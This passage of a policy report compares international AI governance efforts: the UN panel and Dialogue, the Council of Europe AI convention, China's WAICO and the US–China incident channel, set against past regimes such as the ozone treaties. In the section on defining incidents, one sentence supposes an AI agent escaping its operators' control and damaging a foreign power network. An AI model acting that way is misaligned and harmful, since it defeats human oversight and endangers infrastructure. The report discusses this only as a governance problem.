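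According to Tanner and colleagues, the panel's co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise its evidence. Yet parts of the text come very close to recommendations. The panel wrote that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems, and that a UN platform was "one promising option" for continuous talks among developers, governments and scientists. The second suggestion is slightly awkward because the UN created the panel. Some such passages are probably unavoidable, because describing a gap in detail tends to suggest how to fill it.

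Governments at the Dialogue, like those at the summits, have no duty to reconsider anything in response to the experts' findings. They hear a presentation of the panel's report, but there are no control measures for them to review.

### Two days in Geneva

Delegations from 163 countries attended the first Dialogue on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Estimates of total attendance range from over 2,000 to over 4,000 people. The co-chairs' summary gives figures of more than 3,000 participants and over 60 ministers, according to *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* by CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy.

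López and her co-chair, Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, had spent about six months on consultations, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with skills, computing power and institutions) first. Most other groups put safety first. This difference matters because governments will do the negotiating in 2027.

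The co-chairs merged the resolution's seven topics into four themes. After the meeting, they named four areas of "emerging convergence", which roughly correspond to those themes. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out the four areas.

| Theme | Closest area of convergence |
|---|---|
| Opportunities and implications | AI holds great promise if countries weigh it against the risks and build capacity as well as access |
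| Bridging AI divides | Gaps in computing power, data and skills persist, and closing them takes sustained investment |
| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Nobody can govern AI alone, so countries should cooperate more and make their approaches interoperable |
| Human rights | Developers and governments must respect rights, and above all protect children, throughout an AI system's life |

The third row shows the weakest match. A morning of discussion on safety produced agreement that countries should work together, but no shared position on tests, thresholds or incidents. At Seoul in 2024, governments had at least promised to define severe risks. The co-chairs only "observed" the four statements, so no government had to accept them, though it is hard to imagine one objecting.

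Guterres opened the meeting with more specific requests, including a child-safety pledge and a promise to run all AI data centres on renewable energy by 2030. He was also about to present his plan for the global fund. Annalena Baerbock, president of the Assembly, told reporters that the fund would be in place around the time of the next Dialogue but could not give its size.

The United States took part only at the working level, sending a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about AI adoption, economic growth and liberty. Some accounts wrongly describe the country as absent.

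### The "Dialogue of Dialogues"

eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces the programme for the last afternoon, which included a session called "Dialogue of Dialogues". The phrase has since come to stand for the wider idea of the UN connecting existing summits, codes, institutes and regional agreements while leaving each in charge of its own work. The co-chairs also opened an online partnership hub where governments and organisations can list projects and look for partners.

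*Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), from the British foreign-policy institute Chatham House, likens this approach to the UN's climate panel, its health agency and its civil aviation organisation, ICAO. The comparison with ICAO goes too far, because the Dialogue, unlike ICAO, cannot adopt safety standards.

Costa Rica made the most concrete proposal of the meeting. "The world does not need more AI principles", its technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, told the safety session, according to the automatic transcript in the UN's *Thematic discussion 3*. She wanted a common way to prove that developers and governments were applying the principles they already had. She called the first stage "minimal viable interoperability", and asked countries to advance five things before the 2027 Dialogue:

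1. Shared terminology.
2. Risk categories that countries can compare.
3. Consistent documentation of AI systems.
4. Incident reports that one country's authorities can use in another's system.
5. Methods for testing models in many languages.

Later, countries would recognise one another's tests, audits and certificates while keeping their own laws. A hospital AI system that had passed an audit in one country could then enter another without repeating the whole audit.

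Bogantes Zamora argued her case with the panel's numbers, including the 59, 35 and 13 models and the 118 missing countries, a day after the panel presented them. This is a small example of how shared evidence is supposed to work in a negotiation.

Two other speakers indicated how hard the task would be. Yoichi Iida, an adviser to the Japanese government, said a comparison of the G7's Hiroshima code with a Southeast Asian framework for advanced models had found many more similarities than gaps. Syed Ahmed of the Indian technology company Infosys was less encouraging. His company had used AI to try to match different countries' rules, and found that the same term could require different things. In one international standard, he said, "transparency" means that a developer can explain how a model works, while under the EU's AI Act it means keeping logs and other evidence, so someone has to compare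 the rules control by control.

Ten months may be enough to agree on a glossary and an incident-report template, especially since the OECD already has a classification of AI incidents. Recognising one another's tests is a much larger step. The OECD achieved this for chemicals through a binding decision, but new test methods for nanomaterials have still been slow to arrive. Costa Rica also did not name a body to write the shared terms.

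### Authority and a route to action

Before the Dialogue met, Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026), in *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture*, predicted fine words and asked whether any institutions would back them. Afterwards, Hickok, Kakkar and Pielemeier (2026), in *Advancing AI Governance through Practical, Contextualized Policy Ideas*, praised the organisers for including so many groups but criticised a "glaring lack of clarity" about the Dialogue's purpose and its relationship to the summit series.

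Aneja and Gupta (2026) argue in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that the UN has no legal authority to turn discussion into commitments or to hold powerful companies and governments to account. They also argue that another place to discuss AI harms does not solve much, because many of the harms on the agenda are already well documented. They propose that the Dialogue separate the questions that still need debate from the harms that researchers have already established, and use the established harms to set expectations such as mandatory disclosure. Civil-society coalitions had similarly asked for red lines, including bans on social scoring and mass biometric surveillance, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, but none of the four areas of convergence mentions a ban.

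Defenders of the Dialogue mostly concede that it lacks authority. Chatham House accepts that the UN cannot bind the United States or China, or compete with the blocs that each is building, including a new Chinese-led AI organisation. It expects other countries to benefit. Small coalitions could, for example, pool computing power or agree on how to detect deepfakes, and the Dialogue would help others join or copy them. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, said in Geneva that the usual multilateral model dated from the 1950s and that AI needed a more "horizontal" one, in which regulators learn from each other, for instance by linking the supervised trials in which companies test new products.

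Some participants in a Brookings Institution discussion that July also saw the Dialogue as the first real chance for governments in the global South to influence AI governance. One compared the UN's most plausible role to conducting an orchestra.

The defence based on linking existing forums is plausible for standards and training, where countries gain by working together and give up little. But the UN has had trouble connecting even its own projects. On the second day of the Dialogue, a UNESCO official reported 623 capacity-building initiatives across 66 UN bodies, and only 87 initiatives that involved more than one body, according to the UN's *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. Linking forums also does little about risks from frontier models, because the main difficulty is that outsiders lack access to the models and the power to delay a release, and better communication between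 forums would provide neither.

### The Internet Governance Forum

The UN has run a forum like this for two decades. At a summit in Tunis in 2005, governments argued over who should control the internet's address system, which ICANN, a private American non-profit, managed under a contract with the US government. Many countries wanted an international body to take over, and the United States refused. As a compromise, the governments asked the UN Secretary-General to convene the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly meeting of governments, companies, engineers and campaigners with no power to oversee anyone or make binding decisions.

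The forum first met in Athens in 2006, with a five-year mandate. The General Assembly renewed the mandate for five more years in 2010 and ten more in 2015. In December 2025, at the twenty-year review of the Tunis agreements, the Assembly made the forum permanent.

The forum has survived, but its effects are much harder to establish. The easiest to count are the more than 170 national, regional and youth forums that have copied its format. Supporters also credit it with helping to spread internet exchange points in Africa. These connect local networks directly, so traffic between neighbours need not travel through Europe. Engineers' associations and donors were working on these exchange points anyway, and nobody can say how many would have opened without the forum.

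The original dispute over the address system ended in 2016, when the US government let its contract with ICANN lapse. Years of debate at the forum may have made the change easier to accept. But the US government decided to give up its oversight after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance had made that oversight harder to defend, and ICANN's community wrote the plan. The Tunis text allowed the forum to make recommendations where appropriate, but the forum has hardly ever made any. In 2012 a UN working group asked it to produce more tangible results.

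A meeting that cannot make decisions threatens nobody's interests, so it is easy to renew. If the Dialogue on AI also becomes permanent, that will therefore be weak evidence that it has influenced anything.

Jason Pielemeier of the Global Network Initiative, a coalition of companies and human-rights groups, told the Geneva meeting that AI governance could draw on the forum's long experience of including different groups. But the internet already had working technical bodies that could change a standard or a policy, so an engineer who heard a good argument at the forum could take it to them. In AI, a few companies make most of the comparable decisions internally.

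### Where a decision could come

At a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November 2026, Guterres called on governments to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He wanted independent ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses.

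The summit's own text, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, mainly urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in the global South's capacity to use and develop AI. Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips to give every country some basic computing power. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said participants had urged support for an initiative to keep frontier AI under human control, which sounds much like the appeal Finland and Norway had issued in September.

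Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue the framework. Chatham House had already warned that a new Secretary-General could not abolish the Dialogue but might neglect it. The UN calendar offers these occasions:

| When | What happens | What governments can decide |
|---|---|---|
| 3–4 May 2027 | Second Dialogue, in New York | Nothing binding, since it again ends in a summary |
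| During 2027 | Consultations led by the co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea | The "common understandings" |
| After September 2027 | Review of the Global Digital Compact | The future of the panel and the Dialogue |
| 11 February 2029 | The panel members' terms end | Whom to appoint next, if the panel continues |

Tanner and colleagues place the review in May 2027, but the resolution assigns it to the Assembly's 82nd session, which doesn't open until that September. Hickok and colleagues expect the review at the end of that year, so it could fall after Guterres's deadline.

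Governments will have to agree on a text for the first time in this process at the consultations. The resolution sets no voting rule for the consultations. Diplomats will probably seek consensus, which would let the United States weaken the wording or keep out anything resembling a standard. Governments that want more than general priorities will have a better chance in the Assembly, where they can vote.

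At the review, the Assembly "may" consider and decide whether both bodies continue. This is weaker than an expiry date or an ordinary review clause because the Assembly has no duty to act. Participants in the Brookings discussion understood the Dialogue's mandate to cover only one more meeting. But the resolution provides for a meeting every year and leaves open only where the meetings after 2027 will be held, so if the Assembly made no decision, governments could argue over whether the Dialogue still existed.

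The General Assembly could also go beyond renewing the panel and the Dialogue and open negotiations on AI governance. It started the cybercrime negotiations by a divided vote, and the panel's supporters had a far larger majority in February 2026. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes that governments negotiate a single framework instrument with annexes. It would cover subjects including a shared method for evaluating frontier models, poorer countries' access to the technology, and ways for different national rules to work together. The United States could not veto a decision to begin such talks, but it could decline to join the resulting framework, which would then exclude most of the companies whose models it was meant to evaluate.

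## The Council of Europe treaty, China's AI organisation and the US–China talks

The Global Dialogue is open to all 193 UN members but cannot bind any of them. Governments have also tried starting with fewer countries. Since 2024 they have produced a human-rights treaty written mainly by European states and their allies, a Chinese-led organisation in Shanghai, and a dialogue between the United States and China. The US–China dialogue is bilateral, but few global rules would work without these two governments, because they have authority over most of the companies that build frontier AI.

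### A treaty among like-minded states

The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation with 46 member states and is separate from the European Union. According to Eunews, all 46 took part in negotiating its convention on AI, along with the EU and eleven non-member countries, including the United States, Canada and Japan. China did not take part, and neither did Russia, which the other members had expelled in 2022. GPPi, a Berlin research institute, says the negotiations took roughly two years. The framework convention, which covers AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, opened for signature in September 2024.

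The Council of Europe (2024) treaty requires each party to ensure that its public authorities use AI consistently with human rights and that nobody uses AI to undermine courts or democratic institutions. If a welfare office uses AI to refuse someone a benefit, and the decision significantly affects that person's rights, the government must provide ways to get enough information to contest it and to complain to a competent authority. Governments must also manage risks throughout a system's life, require tests before first use where appropriate, and consider whether to ban some uses. Each country must have an independent body to oversee these obligations.

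These duties are binding but loose. A party must "adopt or maintain" suitable measures, so its existing laws may be enough. The convention creates no court or inspectors.

The negotiators argued most about private companies. The United States wanted the convention to cover only public bodies, while the EU wanted companies to have the same duties. Under the compromise, each party must address the risks that companies create, either by applying the convention's principles and obligations to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". Each party declares which it will do and can change its declaration at any time. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* records three choices so far. Norway and the EU will apply the obligations to companies, the EU mainly through its AI Act, and Ukraine will take other measures.

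The convention also exempts much of what worries people about frontier AI. It does not cover national defence. A party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security, provided those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. Research and development on systems not yet available for use is also exempt, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights. A company could therefore spend months training and studying a dangerous model before the convention applied to it.

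The sharpest disagreement over the treaty was among governments that already shared a commitment to human rights, and the narrower membership did not produce a stricter text. Negotiators made the concession on companies largely for the United States, which signed the treaty on the day it opened for signature but has not ratified it.

### How the convention could change

Once the convention is in force, a Conference of the Parties can discuss problems, exchange information about new technology and recommend how to interpret the convention. It has no fixed timetable, and the Council of Europe's secretary general convenes it when necessary or when a majority of the parties or the Committee of Ministers requests a meeting. Parties must report on their compliance within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference may propose ways to bring in experts, but the convention has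 no scientific panel.

The treaty is hard to amend. Any party can propose a change, and the conference gives an opinion on it. The Committee of Ministers, where only the Council of Europe's 46 member states sit, then decides whether to approve it. An approved amendment takes effect thirty days after every party has accepted it. If Japan became a party, it would have no vote in the committee but could block an amendment by never replying. The need for unanimous acceptance makes this rule stricter than the one for the ship-safety amendments that failed in the 1960s.

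The Council of Europe has had trouble with a similar rule. In 2018 it opened for signature an update to its data protection convention. To enter into force, the update needed acceptance by every party or, after five years, by at least 38. It was still not in force at the end of 2024.

There are easier routes. The preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues, so willing parties could write a protocol on frontier models, for example, without waiting for the rest. The conference can recommend a new interpretation, which would not need ratification but would not be binding. A government can also tighten its own declaration on private companies at any time. This is the quickest route, but it changes the rules in only one country.

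The parties cannot use any of these routes yet, because the convention is not in force. It will enter into force just over three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories when Albania signed in June 2026. The EU ratified on 15 May, after the European Parliament gave its consent by 455 votes to 101, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It was still the only signatory to have ratified when the Dutch Treaty Database last recorded a change, on 29 June.

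The EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five required but not towards the three that must come from member states. No EU country has signed separately, so those three will probably have to come from the fifteen member states that have signed, among them Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. Three is easily within reach, so the delay seems to reflect low priority more than opposition.

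The convention is also hard for newcomers to join. Countries that helped negotiate it can sign and ratify it, but any other country outside the Council of Europe needs an invitation that every existing party must agree to. This protects the group's shared values, but each new party gains a veto over later applicants.

### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

China's Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation at a conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, as China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) reported. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists eight more countries that signed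 on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam.

Any state may join the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Its 37 signatories include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Kenya, but not India or any member of the G7 or the EU. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), by SESEC, a project that represents European standards bodies in China, cites a Chinese estimate that the signatories account for nearly half the world's population and territory. Based on national population figures, their share of the world's population is closer to two fifths, and China accounts for a large part of that.

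The agreement creates only a Council, which makes decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, notes that the Council considers geographical balance when electing its chair, but that the agreement does not describe the chair's powers. Two thirds of all members must be present for a decision. If every effort to reach consensus fails, two thirds of the members present and voting can decide, so China has no veto. If all 37 signatories become full members, 25 must attend, and 17 votes could then be enough.

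This procedure is more workable than the consensus rule in the UN's cyber and weapons talks. Magliveras expects the article on voting to cause some problems early on, and gathering 25 delegations may be one of them. The rule's importance also depends on what the Council decides. SESEC lists WAICO's priorities as building AI capacity, matching countries that need technology with suppliers, and supporting the UN's work. None of these would require the Council to set limits on developers.

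### Help for poorer countries, or influence for China

The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) presents WAICO as a response to the global South's call to bridge the digital divide. The UN panel's count of countries missing from the main governance discussions indicates that the need is real. WAICO's founding members also get a vote from the start, whereas Kenya or Indonesia would need an invitation to join the European convention. An Asian diplomat quoted in TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) said China had been "making inroads" in Southeast Asia by helping countries build AI capacity.

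Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, tried to measure what sets the organisation apart. Writing a month before the signing, they compared its proposed design with 14 other AI bodies and agreements. They scored how much each one emphasised certain principles, using 0, 0.5 or 1 for each principle, and combined the scores:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

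On a scale from −2 to +3, WAICO scored +2, the UN's panel and Dialogue scored 0, the Council of Europe convention scored −1.5 and the EU's AI Act scored −2. Guey and colleagues concluded that no functioning international body both opened membership to every state, without a test of values, and centred its agenda on development.

The finding that WAICO's position was empty depends on where one draws the line, since UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics is also open to all and scored +1. The formula also treats rights and development as opposites, so a body that strongly emphasised both could get the same score as one that emphasised neither.

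Guey and colleagues also scored each body out of 5, with one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. WAICO scored only 1 at the time, and they noted that nobody had settled who would pay or who would decide. The signed agreement would raise that score to at least 4, because the features already described cover everything except the budget.

The worry about Chinese influence arises because members have limited technical capabilities. If WAICO matches buyers with suppliers, much of what members buy will probably be Chinese. A ministry that trains its staff on Chinese systems and adopts Chinese methods for testing them may find it expensive to switch later. SESEC compares the organisation to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad, and leaves open whether members will adopt Chinese-led standards.

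This concern is somewhat weaker because China releases models that anyone can download, which a country can run and modify without the maker's permission. But the country still needs chips, data centres and engineers, and may depend on China for those. The two accounts of WAICO are also compatible, since aid can create customers for the donor's companies and still help the people who receive it.

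WAICO's open membership lets Belarus, Iran and Myanmar vote on what the organisation means by "ethical and trustworthy" AI, so it is unlikely to challenge governments that use AI to watch their critics. A better test of its independence from China will be whether its Council ever adopts something Beijing dislikes.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, after Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed to them the previous November. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American restrictions on technology, and the two sides issued no joint statement. In November 2024, the presidents agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a significant agreement between two nuclear powers, but it included no means of verification.

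No second round followed under Biden. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) calls it remarkable that the two leading AI powers went more than two years without another official dialogue. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start a new one when they met in Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced it before the White House formally did, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

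Fudan University describes the 2024 round of US–China talks as an exchange about diplomacy and science, but cites a Reuters report that trade negotiators now coordinate AI issues on both sides. Its analysts therefore expected the agenda to lean towards export controls. Trade officials meet often, so this channel is steadier than occasional meetings of diplomats, but tariff disputes could disrupt its work on AI safety. At their September summit in Washington, Trump and Xi extended their trade truce by only two months.

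Both governments described the AI agreement in statements on 26 September. The Chinese statement was a single page and gave few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). The two accounts match on the main points:

| | White House | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the dialogue | Risks and benefits of "super intelligence", or "SI" | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
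| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For AI-related incidents |

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) used "artificial intelligence" instead. The difference is probably harmless in a press release, but it could matter in a definition of what the two sides must report, because many serious incidents could involve systems that nobody would call superintelligent.

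Both accounts refer to the "next" meeting, which suggests the governments counted an earlier one. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported plans for talks before Xi's visit. Berkowitz writes that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worked on the incident channel at meetings with Chinese officials the weekend before the summit.

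There is little information about November. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from a Russian state news outlet, quotes Bessent as telling the National Committee on US-China Relations in a speech, "we have begun that important work". He described the dialogue as established but spoke of a direct channel that the countries were still setting up. The report includes no agenda, list of participants or decision from a November round.

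### What counts as an incident

When the channel was announced, Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it and what each side would have to disclose. Suppose an American company's AI agent escaped its operators' control and damaged a Chinese power company's network. Beijing would need to know quickly that this was an accident. But to explain it, Washington might have to reveal how the agent got in, exposing a weakness that China could exploit elsewhere. Each government therefore has a reason to want warnings from the other but give few itself.

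The Cold War precedent that Berkowitz mentions had the same gap. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct line in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. They did not promise until 1971 to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. In 1987 they agreed to open permanent centres for exchanging notices. Countries can therefore set up a channel without defining its use and add rules later, though in this case the first rule took eight years.

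A hotline is also useless if the other side doesn't answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. The two governments agreed in September 2026 to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, which may reduce that risk.

Limiting the talks to the United States and China lets them speak confidentially and prevents any third country from holding up an agreement. But other countries that would suffer from an AI accident are excluded, and there is no secretariat to keep the talks going when relations worsen. The gap after the 2024 talks shows how easily such an exchange can lapse.

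### How small agreements spread

Some agreements between a few countries have grown to include many. In July 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union took less than two weeks to finish a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They opened it to every country, and more than a hundred signed within months. France and China did not join, and they tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

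The founders of the test-ban treaty also kept control of its rules. An amendment needs the approval of a majority of the parties, including all three founders. In 1991 the parties held a conference on extending the ban to underground tests, which many non-nuclear states wanted, but the United States opposed the change and it was not adopted. More than a hundred countries had joined the treaty, but they could not amend it without the founders' consent. A US–China agreement that later admitted other countries could easily leave them in the same position.

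The Council of Europe's own example is the cybercrime convention it opened for signature in Budapest in 2001. Like the AI convention, it needed five ratifications to take effect, which it did in 2004. More than 75 countries have since joined, including the United States and Japan. Police in each member country can reach a contact point in every other member country at any hour, and they have a legal route for requesting electronic evidence. Countries that never joined have copied the convention's definitions of computer crimes into their own laws.

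The Budapest convention also contributed to a diplomatic split. Russia refused to sign, objecting to a clause that could let foreign investigators obtain data stored on its territory, and promoted the UN cybercrime treaty instead. Even so, the UN treaty's drafters borrowed heavily from the European text, so the rival treaty spread many of the same rules.

The AI convention gives countries less reason to join than the Budapest convention did, because members gain no access to evidence, computing power or markets. It may be most likely to spread if legislators elsewhere copy parts of it, such as the right to contest a decision. WAICO offers training and technology, so it could grow faster, but it has not yet produced rules that others could copy. If Washington and Beijing agreed on a definition of a serious AI incident, other governments could adopt it without joining their talks.

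### When rival bodies divide countries

Guey and colleagues interpret WAICO as "competitive regime creation", political scientists' term for dissatisfied states building a new institution to challenge the rules of an existing one. The lists of signatories support this interpretation. Of the 57 signatories to the two agreements, only Georgia has signed both. Serbia belongs to the Council of Europe but has signed only the Chinese-led agreement.

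The division is not yet rigid. Kenya signed the WAICO agreement and was also a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes. Guterres attended WAICO's signing ceremony, and the organisation says it will support the UN. Countries that both sides are courting can gain from the rivalry, for instance by asking each for better terms on training or computing power.

A lasting split is most likely in technical rules. If regulators in one group refused to accept safety tests from the other, a company selling a medical AI system in both would have to test it twice or choose one market. Companies that had paid to meet one set of rules would then lobby to keep it, and governments would find it harder to change course. Costa Rica's proposal that countries recognise one another's tests would help, because neither group would have to join the other's institution.

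## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Four of the processes have changed their rules because of new evidence. The parties to the Montreal Protocol tightened the CFC limits, the IAEA widened its inspections after Iraq, NIH relaxed its precautions for recombinant DNA, and the OECD adapted its chemical tests to nanomaterials. Four others had years to do something similar and did not: the genome-editing summits, the nanotechnology dialogue, the UN cyber talks and the talks on autonomous weapons. The atomic plan of 1946 is a fifth failure, since it never took effect. The AI bodies are too new to put in either group.

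The table measures time from when participants first met to discuss joint action. For ozone that was March 1977, when representatives of 32 countries adopted a research plan, according to NOAA's *Plan of Action on the Ozone Layer*. An institution here means a treaty, a standing body or a set of enforceable rules. Where possible, the last column gives the time from a finding to the new rule. The IAEA's entry starts with Iraq because the agency's earlier expansions had more to do with politics and the spread of reactors.

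| Case | Convenor | Decision rule | Shared evidence | What it created | First talks to first institution | First evidence-based revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | UN Environment Programme | Consensus, with a two-thirds vote in reserve | Expert panels | Two treaties and a fund | 8 years (1977–1985) | 3 years (1988–1991), by adjustment |
| Nuclear energy | UN, then the United States | Security Council veto in 1946; mostly majority votes on the IAEA's Board | Expert study, then inspectors' findings | IAEA | 11 years (1946–1957) | About 1 year for Board decisions; 6 years for the model protocol (1991–1997), which each state must accept |
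| Recombinant DNA | American scientists | Conference vote, then one agency's decision | Laboratory tests | NIH *Guidelines* | 16 months (1975–1976) | 18 months (1977–1979), by agency decision |
| Genome editing | Science academies | Organisers' statement | Safety studies | Further summits | None in 11 years (2015–2026) | None |
| Nanotechnology dialogue | US National Science Foundation | None, as participants could not commit governments | None agreed | Further meetings | None (2004–2008) | None |
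| Nanomaterial tests | OECD | Members' agreement | Reviews of test methods | Working party and test guidelines | 2 years (2004–2006) | 6 years (2006–2012), by new guidance |
| Cyber operations | UN General Assembly | Consensus | None | Voluntary norms and a permanent forum | 21 years (2004–2025) | None |
| Autonomous weapons | Parties to the weapons convention | Consensus | None | Draft elements | None in 12 years (2014–2026) | None |
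| AI summits | Host governments | Each government signs or declines | International AI Safety Report | Network of testing institutes | 1 year (2023–2024) | None for rules; joint tests changed within 8 months |
| UN panel and Dialogue | UN | General Assembly majority | The panel's reports | A panel and a yearly meeting | About 2 years (2023–2025) | None yet |
| European AI convention | Council of Europe | Every party must accept an amendment | None | Treaty, not in force by mid-2026 | About 2 years, to signature in 2024 | None |
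| WAICO | China | Two-thirds vote if consensus fails | None | Council and secretariat | 1 year (2025–2026) | None |
| US–China talks | The two governments | Both must agree | None | Planned dialogue and incident channel | No standing body since 2024 | None |

### Crisis, few actors and agreed science

Crisis, a common explanation for why governments build institutions, fits these cases poorly. Nobody had fallen ill when the biologists met at Asilomar, and governments signed the Vienna Convention two months before they learned of the Antarctic ozone loss. Crises did occur in several of the cases that failed. Hackers cut off power in Ukraine in the same month that the General Assembly endorsed the cyber norms, and the norms did not change. After the birth of gene-edited twins, China made it a crime to implant an edited embryo, but the international response produced only non-binding recommendations.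 Even after Hiroshima, governments took more than a decade to create an agency.

Crises do seem to make existing institutions act faster. In April 1991 the Security Council asked the IAEA to oversee the dismantling of Iraq's nuclear weapons programme. By October the agency's staff had submitted a first proposal for stronger safeguards, and the Board had agreed to consider such measures by the following February, according to Mayhew (2023). The staff could move quickly partly because one of their main proposals reaffirmed the agency's existing right to special inspections. Researchers at Chatham House (2026) consider coordination on AI close to impossible at present, and urge states and companies to work out now how they would cooperate after an AI-driven crisis.

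Having only a few key actors should also make agreement easier, but having few places where somebody can apply a rule seems to help more. The small number of actors probably did help with CFCs. But the 1946 talks came down to two governments and still failed, and the United States and China went more than two years between official rounds on AI. In the weapons talks, a few military powers were enough to stop a large majority. NIH, by contrast, regulated many scattered laboratories fairly easily because it paid for most of them.

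*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of AI dangers, names three conditions behind the Montreal Protocol's success: clear scientific consensus, alternative technologies, and economic arrangements that made cooperation attractive to developing countries. The dates only partly support the claim about consensus. Scientists still disagreed about the cause of the ozone hole when governments signed the protocol, so consensus mattered more for tightening the limits than for adopting them.

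Experts have also agreed in other cases, with little effect. In 1946 they were unanimous that atomic control was technically feasible. The organisers of the genome summits have consistently called heritable editing unsafe for now, but they cannot stop a clinic from trying it.

### Procedure, inducements, tasks and powerful states

The best evidence on revision procedures comes from the ozone meeting in London in June 1990. The same governments, with the same evidence, adopted both an adjustment and an amendment to the Montreal Protocol. The adjustment took effect just over eight months later, according to dates given by the Marine Mammal Commission. The amendment, which added new chemicals and the Multilateral Fund, took more than 25 months and entered into force on 10 August 1992, according to InforMEA's *The amendment to the Montreal Protocol*. UNEP's *Ozone Timeline* dates the universal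 ratification of the protocol's first four amendments to 2014.

Ratification can take far longer than that. In October 1999, IAEA members approved a change to the agency's Board. The change needs 120 acceptances and had 68 in June 2025, according to the IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (2025). Niger and Senegal have since accepted it, the Dutch government's Treaty Database shows. At the recent rate of about two acceptances a year, the remaining 50 would take another 25 years.

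A fast procedure helps only governments that want to act. The parties to the ozone treaty could restrict feedstocks or nitrous oxide but have not. The cyber norms need no ratification, yet the list has not changed in ten years.

The ozone procedure is also useful because the treaty ties it to evidence. Under the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), the parties decide on adjustments on the basis of their panels' assessments. Halons, which people used to fight fires, show how much the rules could change. In 1987 negotiators thought halons so essential that they agreed only to freeze their use. Five years later the parties agreed that developed countries would give them up by 1994, as UNEP's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2012) recounts.

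Money or market access separates the successes from the failures better than any other factor on the list. The ozone treaties had a fund and trade restrictions, NIH had grants, and the OECD's tests gave companies access to several markets at once. The Non-Proliferation Treaty rests on a similar exchange. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), in discussing models for AI governance, describes how states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them, and in return the nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament and share peaceful technology with countries that comply with safeguards. The genome summits, the nanotechnology dialogue and the two sets of UN talks on security offered nothing comparable.

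Inducements do not always work. They did not keep North Korea in the treaty, and they have not persuaded Iran to open its bombed sites. Even where inducements accompany success, they may not be the whole cause, because governments may be more willing to pay for institutions they already want. WAICO offers training and technology but so far has no rules that members must follow to receive them.

All four successes also had a concrete technical task. Their experts had to set dates for phasing out particular chemicals, account for nuclear material, match experiments to precautions, or check whether a test worked. The nanotechnology dialogue had no such task, and the genome summits had one mixed with a moral question. The weapons talks count against this condition, because the experts had produced a fairly detailed text by September 2026 but two governments still resisted turning it into law.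 The AI institutes' joint tests are technical and have adapted quickly, but no company has to act on the results.

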